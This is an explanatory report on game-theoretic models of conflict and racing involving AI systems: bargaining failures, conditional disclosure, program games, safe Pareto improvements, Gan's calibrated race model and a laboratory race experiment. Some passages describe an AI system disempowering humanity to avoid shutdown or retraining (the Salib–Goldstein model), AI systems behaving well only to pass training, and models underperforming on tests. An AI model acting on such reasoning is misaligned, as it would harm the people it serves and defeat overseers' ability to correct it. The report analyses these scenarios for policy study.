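States that bargain often cannot prove how strong they are or commit to keeping a promise. AI systems that negotiate for people, or for goals of their own, might be able to do both. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that a system could let its counterpart inspect copies of it, or that two systems could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. These abilities would remove two of Fearon's causes of war, but they would also let a system commit to a threat, or to a demand that nobody else will accept.

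### Why capable systems might still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask whether systems capable of starting a destructive conflict would also be capable of avoiding it. They doubt it, especially for the first advanced systems. A system might be able to launch a serious attack before it can redesign itself to be transparent, and one that took the time to redesign itself might fall behind its rivals. Even much later, the only way to learn how willing a very complex system is to fight might be to simulate it in many situations, which would take a lot of computation.

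Openness also doesn't solve what Clifton calls miscoordination. A system may have to decide what to demand before it knows what its rivals have committed to. Each can then make a demand that suits the opponent it expects but not the one it faces.

### Two ideas of a fair split

Two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over how to divide 100 units of computing power from a data centre that their developers built together. A's developer paid 70% of the cost, so A considers a 70:30 split fair, while B considers 50:50 fair. If both insist, the talks fail and each gets 0. If only one insists, it gets the split it wants, and if neither does, they settle on 60:40.

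If B is flexible, A gets 70 by insisting and 60 by being flexible. If B insists, A gets 0 by insisting and 50 by being flexible. A should therefore insist if it thinks the chance that B will insist is below 17%. By the same reasoning, B should insist if it thinks the chance that A will insist is below 25%. Two systems that each expect a flexible opponent will both insist and get nothing, even though neither is spiteful or has miscalculated.

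Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for systems that disagree about fairness. Each sometimes accepts a split it thinks unfair, but not often enough for the other to gain from it. A would accept 50:50 just under 60% of the time, so B could expect no more than 30, its fair share by A's standard. If B exaggerated and demanded 60, A would accept just under half the time, so B could still expect no more than 30. B would accept 70:30 about 71% of the time. Exaggerating no longer helps and most talks succeed, but two honest systems still fail to agree in 29% to 40% of cases, depending on whose split is proposed.

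*Boomerang*, a protocol posted online, requires a delay before any commitment binds. At the end of the delay, each system confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others decide. A and B could discover during the delay that their demands add up to 120. The delay helps only if every system observes it, because a system that could bind itself immediately would gain by doing so.

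### Conflict that overseers want and conflict they don't

An AI system may fight because the people it works for want it to. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems that faithfully carry out people's intentions will inherit the conflicts between those people, and will act too fast for human institutions to settle them. Clifton and colleagues set aside fights that people want, because redesigning the AI would not change what those people want. They concentrate on *unendorsed* conflict, which a system's overseer, on reflection, would not have endorsed when deploying the system.

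A system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its overseer wants. Clifton and colleagues argue that this may not be enough to prevent unendorsed conflict, because a well-meaning system can still bargain badly or misunderstand how its overseer feels about conflict. In the example above, B's overseer might have been glad to take 30, but B may have learned from records of human negotiations that people call anything below half unacceptable, without learning that this is often a bluff.

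The strongest objection to the claim that intent alignment is not enough to prevent conflict is that an intent-aligned system would ask its overseer before doing anything irreversible. If a system misjudges one dispute in ten, and its overseer misses one in ten of those mistakes, only 1% of disputes lead to an unwanted fight. But the overseer may rely on the same system for advice and so share its mistakes, which would push the figure towards 10%. Clifton and colleagues add that the system may have locked in a bad way of bargaining long before the dispute, or a catastrophe may have left the overseer unable to intervene. And when each side is racing to commit first, stopping to ask could let the other side win, so an overseer may tell the system not to ask.

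That last case reveals a difficulty with the definition. Suppose B's overseer thinks A is 20% likely to insist. Insisting is then worth 40 to B on average, and being flexible is worth 38, so the overseer may reasonably tell B to insist. If the talks collapse, the overseer has lost a gamble that it endorsed. Many clashes between intent-aligned systems could be of this kind. Better ways to bargain might prevent them, but a better understanding of the overseer's wishes would not.

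Clifton and colleagues also argue that intent alignment may not be necessary, because developers might make a system less prone to conflict even if they fail to give it the goals they intended. Their main example is spite, which means placing negative value on the other side's payoff. In the earlier war example with even odds, the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.35 to 0.65. If each system subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. If each subtracts the other's full payoff, only an exactly equal split is as good as war for both. Training that rewards a system purely for outscoring an opponent encourages spite, and developers can remove that incentive without knowing what other goals the system will develop.

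It is less clear whether the benefit would last. A system that has learned to recognise training may behave well to pass, whatever its goals, so developers would have to influence it before it learns to do so. A system could also be spiteful towards one opponent in training without being spiteful in general. Given these problems, Clifton and colleagues suggest only that developers have a better chance of changing a broad trait such as spite in a misaligned system than of teaching it careful bargaining.

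### Disclosure with conditions attached

An AI system may be able to prove its strength but have good reason not to. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country whose army has a weak point. Inspectors assessing the army's strength would also learn where to attack it.

In the earlier example, a follower that thought the leader was 30% likely to be strong offered it 0.35. A strong leader would fight, leaving itself with 0.65 and the follower with 0.05. Now suppose the follower offers 0.70 to a leader that proves through an inspection that it is strong, and 0.35 to any other. If the inspection also lets the follower do 0.10 of damage through a weak point, a strong leader that agrees to it ends up with 0.60. This is less than the 0.65 it would get by fighting, so it still prefers to fight.

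*Conditional disclosure* removes the obstacle. The leader reveals its strength only if the follower has committed to give it 0.70 and not to exploit anything it learns. A strong leader then gets 0.70 instead of 0.65, and the follower gets 0.30 instead of 0.05. A weak leader accepts 0.35 as before. The follower has reason to commit because, before it knows whether the leader is strong or weak, it expects 0.545 with the scheme and 0.47 without it.

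DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with this ability can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. In practice, showing a rival the code that contains a commitment may also reveal the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that both systems place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it. Both sides would have to trust that the environment is sealed, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires.

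### Programs that read each other's code

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the start of this report, both players get 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

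This solution is fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version depends on behaviour instead. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but the 5% chance ends the chain after 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects against his gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, well below the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

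Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program gets 0.95 and another defector gets 1. Code-reading makes cooperation possible but not certain, and it doesn't settle which agreement the players choose. A and B could use matching programs to enforce either a 70:30 or a 50:50 split, but if each wrote its own preferred split into its program, they would still disagree over the split.

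*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises another objection, that players may in practice be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code. A player would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code making its decisions. If the player is a neural network, its commitments may be hidden among billions of numbers, so reading the code might reveal little about what it will do.

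### Replacing a fight with a cheaper one

Players who cannot agree on a split may still agree to make their conflict less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider people who have representatives, such as AI systems, play a game for them, and who can jointly change the representatives' instructions. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves no player worse off and someone better off, however the representatives would have played, so the people don't have to agree about who would have won.

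Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on chicken:

| What the two players do | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The gains come from an option that one player would never choose on its own, which is to concede fully, taking 0 and giving the other player 8. The agreement lets the players use this option and share the 8. If both dare in the replacement game, they draw lots, and the original crash happens only five times in twelve.

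Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the replacement game has the same strategic structure as the original. In the equilibrium where players randomise, each dares one time in six in both games, and the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. But if only the payoff for a crash were softened, from −9 to −2, each player would dare two times in five. They would crash in 16% of games instead of 3%, and the average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

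The guarantee therefore depends on players treating the replacement exactly as they would have treated the original. This is plausible for two programs that respond only to the structure of the payoffs, but less so for governments, which may behave differently when the stakes are money instead of lives.

Players also have to choose among the possible improvements, which could restart the original disagreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another has these values reversed, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If the assistants can renegotiate, they can fall back on the third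 slot. Neither loses bargaining power by being willing to do this, because each would get at least 1 from any efficient agreement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will accept a fallback of this kind if they are sure that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. But the fallback guarantees each player only the least it could get from an efficient agreement, which can be very little. If A and B could divide the 100 units in any way, one efficient division would give everything to A and another would give everything to B. Each would then be guaranteed 0, which is what it gets when talks collapse. If a collapse meant a war in which each side lost 50, each would be 50 better off with the same guarantee. Safe Pareto improvements are therefore more useful for preventing outcomes worse than surrender than for settling who gets what.

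The version in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses commitments that others can check after the game, so players don't need to read each other's code beforehand. In later work, they find that improvements exist in many more randomly generated games if players can also pay each other. Clifton describes a related idea, the *surrogate goal*. An overseer designs an AI system to respond to threats of something harmless, such as a simulation of clouds, just as it would respond to threats against the overseer. Someone who wants to extort money can then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody suffers if they carry it out. This fails if they have a reason to prefer the real target, as an enemy motivated by spite would.

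### Contracts between people and AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), model a conflict between humanity and an AI system that has different goals and is powerful enough to threaten people but not certain to defeat them. Humanity can attack by shutting the system down or retraining it, and the system can attack by trying to disempower people permanently. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A player that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both attack because each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does.

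Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. A contract not to attack would achieve little, because no court could punish a side that had won. Contracts to trade could discourage attacks, because an attack destroys the trading partner and all the gains from future trade. If trade adds x to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff becomes 3,000 + x, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner once x is above 2,000. The game then becomes a stag hunt, and a player should keep the peace only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is at least 1,000/(x − 1,000). This threshold is 50% when x is 3,000 and 11% when x is 10,000.

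Trade prevents conflict only if both sides gain enough from it. If trade is worth 3,000 to humanity but only 1,000 to the AI system, the system still prefers to attack, and humanity, expecting this, attacks too. An AI system that could own nothing would have little to gain from trade, which is why the proposal includes property rights.

For trade to prevent an attack, the AI system must also expect to keep needing people. At a discount rate of 10% a year, trade worth 200 a year forever has a present value of 2,000. If the system expects to replace human workers within five years, trade has to be worth about 500 a year to reach the same value. Even that may not be enough, because the system could trade for five years and then attack. Humanity would therefore have reason to strike first, as a declining state does in a preventive war. Property rights could shorten the time the system needs people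 by letting it buy its own computers and robots.

Another criticism is that the model exaggerates the danger. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses examples from nature to argue that powerful rivals with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Salib and Goldstein instead assume that a surprise attack is decisive. If the payoff from attacking alone were 2,500 because the winner suffered heavy losses, the game would be a stag hunt even without contracts, though each side would need to be 67% sure that the other would not attack. The examples from nature are reassuring only if neither side can eliminate the other without heavy losses, and AI might enable one side to do so.

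"Humanity" is also an odd player, because companies and governments would decide separately whether to shut a system down, and one of them could start a fight that the others didn't want. They could also take back the rights they had granted. An AI system deciding whether to keep the peace would have to judge whether people would still honour its contracts once they had found a safe way to retrain it.

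## Putting numbers into a model

Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces stated facts or assumptions. Most of the worked examples so far used round numbers to show how a mechanism works and are not forecasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, goes further and gives figures in months and probabilities for a race between three developers. Gan lists the source of each number used in the calibration, so readers can examine each one.

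### The parts of Gan's model

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 to 1 over this period. Each developer chooses once what share of its compute to use for capability research. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

- **Compute** doubles every six months, whatever the developers choose.
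- **Capability** grows with the square root of the compute spent on research. AI also helps with the work, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast by the end. At full speed the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three.
- **Safety knowledge** builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.
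- **Hazard** has the two sources described earlier, having a dangerous capability and advancing to a new one. Gan gives them equal weight at full speed.
- **The prize** goes to one developer, and arriving early improves the odds. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third.

A disaster at any developer wipes out the payoffs of all three. Each developer therefore maximises

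e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where H is the industry's total hazard over the period, T is the developer's own arrival date, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, B is what the developer keeps if it loses the contest, Π is the prize (three times B) and p is its chance of winning.

### Why halving research barely delays arrival

With Gan's numbers, a developer that spends a share x of its compute on research arrives after T months, where

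2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At x = 50%, T is 18 months. At x = 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research budget therefore adds only about four months to T.

Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with half the compute still works at 71% of the speed. If compute stayed constant, 18 months of work would take 25.5 months. But compute keeps growing, so a delayed developer does the remaining work with more chips and finishes in 22.1 months.

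Long delays therefore require extreme cuts to research. To arrive after 69 months, a developer has to reduce research to 0.06% of its compute. By then its compute would have grown about 2,900-fold, compared with eightfold after 18 months. Gan assumes this growth, but investors seem unlikely to pay for it regardless of how slowly the technology improves.

### What drives the race

Gan defines the *value of a month* as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. When all three developers spend 50% on research, it is 8.3 percentage points. Developers slow down until the value of a month falls to the *hurdle*, Gan's term for the level at which further delay is no longer worthwhile.

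Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a developer because of discounting, and another 2.5% because it improves the odds of winning the prize. A developer that delays alone for a month therefore gives up 2.75%, but removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. It accepts the delay only if the safety benefit of a month's joint delay is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule delays every developer equally, nobody's odds of winning change and the delay brings the full safety benefit, so that benefit needs to be only 0.25%.

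| Arrangement | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, each counts a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, each counts all its own hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months follow from the arrival formula.) A common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of the 69 points, or 91%, which leaves only 9% for the shared hazard. If developers first start counting all the hazard from their own research, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then provides the remaining 39% of the reduction. The contest's average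 share over the two orders is 65%.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard triples the weight of every reason to hurry, including the prize, relative to the hazard. Asking what percentage of the race is due to competition is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A modeller who reports such a split should report it for both orders.

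Publishing all findings immediately would remove both causes. Every developer would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would face the full hazard of whatever it added. In the model, they slow down to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. Gan points out that real publication would come with delays, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too. The last problem could be decisive, since a US industry that published everything would give away its lead.

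Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the common rule. If one developer alone cuts research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times B, and by speeding up if it is less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times B, so they do neither.

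More safety spending lowers the chance of disaster, but the racers offset part of the benefit by doing more research, as in the risk compensation model. If all three have to spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, they raise research from 50% to 75% of compute, and the chance of disaster falls to 54%. It would be 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety spending.

### Where the numbers come from

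The inputs that matter most are judgements. Several come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's worked example |
| Chance of disaster at full speed | 75% | The same example |
| Chance of disaster after a 12-month pause | 40% | The same example, for a different policy |
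| Number of developers | 3 | The same example |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption, which can be checked |
| Research share when racing | 50% | Imposed by Gan |
| Prize as a share of the industry's value | One half | Gan's assumption |
| Benefit of safety research | 0.086 units of knowledge a month | Fitted to give the 40% |
| Benefit of a head start | Odds rise 2.5 times per year | Fitted to give the 50% |

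The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. The 18 months and the 75% for racing developers are therefore inputs to Gan's model, not findings. Gan used them to calculate what would happen under other arrangements.

The 40% figure has even less support. In the AI Futures Project's example, it is the risk when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses the same figure for a simple 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. But the AI Futures Project thinks time late in the takeoff is much more valuable than time at the start, because the danger is greater then and AI can help more with safety. If so, an early pause would leave a risk above 40%, and Gan's calibration no longer works if the figure is above about 49%.

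The strength of the contest isn't independent evidence either. Discounting and the shared hazard explain a hurdle of only 0.75%, and Gan sets the contest's strength to account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be if developers spent half their compute on research, but not that it is that strong.

### Where the calibration fails

If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% research an equilibrium. The same 75% chance of disaster is then spread over fewer months, so each month spent at a dangerous level adds more risk, and moving through faster reduces that exposure. With an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay removes 10.8 points of hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, it still removes about 11 points but adds 6.4. A developer whose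 rivals spend 50% would then do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as it can than by matching them. The 13-month threshold falls within the range of median forecasts for this period from the AI Futures Project's own model, which run from nine to 18 months.

The calibration also fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%. The value of a month is then so low that developers would use more than half their compute for research even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume an 18-month takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but someone who believed them couldn't use this version of the model.

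The race can persist even when calibration fails. If Gan keeps the original contest strength instead of refitting it, developers facing a nine-month or 12-month takeoff spend 95% of their compute on research, the most the model allows.

### What can be measured now

Compute is the easiest input to check, but the figures are still estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, built its January 2026 count from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because chip makers often don't publish sales. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. Gan's doubling every six months is equivalent to fourfold growth a year. Over 69 months, capacity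 would grow about 960-fold at the AI Index's rate and about 2,900-fold at Gan's.

The United States received about 72% of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received less than 10%. These are also Epoch AI's estimates, reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* (2026). China's share of chips by number was 18%, so a modeller who counted chips instead of measuring their performance would nearly double China's estimated share of computing power.

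National compute totals can also understate a country's ability to compete at the frontier. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the key question is whether China can concentrate enough compute in one company to match the leaders. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees that China can do this for a few high-priority projects, but finds that its smaller total limits how many companies can compete, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. So a model of who reaches a capability first needs the compute of each side's largest project, while a model of economic or military use needs the national totals.

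Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones are given in months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more", and the AI Futures Project puts it at about four to eight. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate of 6.5 months by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would be worth about 13 months, and that China recovers roughly half of this through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The leading Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so these figures also roughly indicate how far open models trail the frontier.

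The size of the American lead depends on the measure. The best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind in March 2026 on a ranking based on users' preferences. But a joint US and British assessment of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model released in July, found it well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A model of competition for customers and a model of conflict may therefore need different values for the lead.

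Distillation also means that the lead isn't fixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a technique that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, so a follower gains on the leader only through techniques that help it more. Distillation helps followers more because it needs a leader to copy. The AI Futures Project expects that if American companies halted, China would take about a year to catch up, longer than the present gap, because it would have less to learn from.

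This estimate changes Gan's main result, because Gan's common rule binds only domestic developers and is unlikely to last for years after a foreign rival has overtaken them. If the rule can delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version has developers spend 7.7% of their compute on research. Takeoff then takes 30 months, and the chance of disaster is 47%. With a six-month delay, Gan's formulas give a chance of about 62%. The measured lead therefore suggests that the rule would lower the chance of disaster from 75% to somewhere between 47% and 62%, rather than to 5.8%, unless other countries slow down too.

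The pace of capability and the degree of research automation are harder to measure. Outsiders can track capability with indices that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, but companies use some models internally before release and could make them underperform on tests. The outside estimate of Anthropic's progress mentioned at the start covers only well-specified tasks. The AI Futures Project judges automation by whether a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, so by those forecasts Gan's takeoff period has probably not begun. Outsiders generally cannot see the share of compute that each company devotes to capability research, which is the input that drives Gan's model.

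### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases a simpler calculation on compute, the input that is easiest to estimate. Pacing here means running research below full speed, for instance under a cap on research compute, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack argues that the real US advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research.

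A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is very close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If the American company gave up some of its lead to improve safety and security, it could later match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its own compute. The 29% doesn't depend on the square-root rule, because equal compute gives equal speed under any such rule.

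Deployment favours the United States more. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left to run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces, while the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

Parrack adds that pacing may delay companies less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their systems from theft, which could erase a lead overnight. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar calculation for milder measures. It started from a tenfold advantage in compute and estimated that concrete safety demands might affect the race by 1% to 2%.

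The argument has weak points, several of which Parrack raises. China might pool all its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, in which case a company with less than a ninth of the US total would have less compute than the Chinese project. Export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Forethought, which published the analysis, summarises the answer as "probably" and says the risks lie mostly in "double whammies", where two things go wrong together.

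A worked example shows why. Start with the 3.5-fold advantage between companies and the square-root rule.

| | Export controls hold | Controls fail and China's compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed research | US 1.87 times as fast | US 1.32 times as fast |
| Research compute cut to a third | US 1.08 times as fast | US 0.76 times as fast |

The American company stays ahead if either thing happens, but falls behind if both do. Testing each risk separately would miss this.

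### Testing how much the numbers matter

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see which conclusions change with them. A modeller can do it in six steps.

1. Label every input as measured, judged or fitted. Judged inputs need the widest ranges.
2. Give each input a range and a reason for it, such as the spread between forecasters.
3. Change one input at a time, once with the fitted inputs recalculated and once with them held fixed. In Gan's model, a 12-month takeoff makes the calibration fail in the first case and gives a faster race in the second.
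4. Change inputs together where the same event could move both, or where one makes the other worse.
5. Change the structure as well as the numbers, for instance by adding a foreign rival or removing the causes in a different order.
6. Find the value at which the conclusion reverses, and judge how likely that value is.

Gan does most of this, though largely one input at a time. The contest strength stays fixed throughout the table except in the 25% and 36-month rows, where Gan refits it.

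| Change to the baseline | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule | Contest's part, if removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% | 91% |
| Chance of disaster at full speed is 25% | 25% | 3.8% | 69% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 75% | 3.8% | 92% |
| Takeoff takes 12 months | 79% | 7.9% | 92% |
| Prize is a quarter of industry value | 49% | 5.8% | 86% |
| Safety research is a quarter less effective | 89% | 7.4% | 91% |
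| Safety research is twice as effective | 44% | 3.5% | 91% |

In every row, developers move faster than they would jointly choose to, and a common rule makes disaster less likely. This result depends on the assumption, kept in every row, that safety knowledge grows with time. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers would not slow down, either while racing or under a common rule.

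The claim that the contest is the main cause is less robust. With a 25% chance of disaster at full speed, the contest's share averages 44% across the two orders of removal. As that chance falls towards 12%, the share falls to zero, even when Gan removes the contest first. The finding that one developer's restraint has a weak effect is less tested, since Gan reports it only for the baseline prize, which is exactly the value at which rivals' responses change direction.

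The risk under a common rule depends far more on how long other countries would let the developers wait than on any input in the table. The risks are low and vary little from row to row because, in every row, the common rule stretches the takeoff to more than three years and there is no foreign rival to overtake the developers. With the 12-month limit on delay, the risk is 47% in the baseline and 43% with a 36-month takeoff.

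## Testing the models against behaviour

Researchers can't yet compare a model's chance of disaster with what actually happens, because nobody has built superintelligence. Even the outcome would tell them little, since a safe arrival wouldn't refute Gan's 75% chance of disaster for racing developers. They can instead test what a model implies about behaviour along the way, such as whether a developer will cut corners when its rival does, or refuse to slow down alone.

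An observation counts against a model only if the model makes it unlikely. Suppose a modeller thinks an industry is equally likely to be racing or pacing, and then a developer stops for a few weeks to repair a fault. If such a stop has an 80% chance of happening in a racing industry and a 90% chance in a pacing one, the modeller should raise the probability of pacing only to 53%. If a six-month pause had a 5% chance under racing and a 40% chance under pacing, observing one would raise the probability of pacing from 50% to 89%. The modeller should write down these chances in advance, because almost any pause is easy to explain afterwards.

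In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so a surprising result casts doubt on the model's assumptions about how people choose. The experiment can't show whether real companies face those payoffs. Evidence from real companies covers the players being modelled, but outsiders have to guess what they want and know.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

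Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one got 0.6. At the end of the race, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. After each round, players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

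The table gives a player's expected points in an average race of nine rounds, if both players make the same choice throughout.

| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose between these two strategies faces a stag hunt.

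Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play safe more often when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held in the main sample of 338 people. Participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

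The payoffs may partly explain why the higher maximum made no difference. A player whose rival is always safe needs only one unsafe choice to win outright. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback but raises the player's expected points from 59 to 99. So even the highest maximum gave players little reason to avoid unsafe development altogether.

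Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant, but the groups also differed in who took part. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the maximum risk is no longer clear.

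### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had just played unsafe, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This fits the conditional strategies in the evolutionary race model.

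The effect is smaller in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that analysis, when a participant has just played safe, a rival's unsafe choice raises the odds that the participant plays unsafe next by only about a third, and the result is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Participants were paired at random, so any lasting similarity between partners probably came from their influence on each other. It is less clear from the data whether one round's choice causes the next.

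The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less secure. The coefficients of the fullest analysis imply that the effect of position depends on what both players have just done:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

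People take more risk when they are behind in only the first two rows. The first result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's opening choice. A simpler analysis, which estimates one effect of position for all situations, gives a slight effect in the opposite direction. Position is also hard to interpret because unsafe choices put people ahead, so players may be in the lead just because they are reckless. The idea is still plausible, since earlier experiments with contests often found that people take greater risks when they are unlikely to win. An experimenter could test it properly by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

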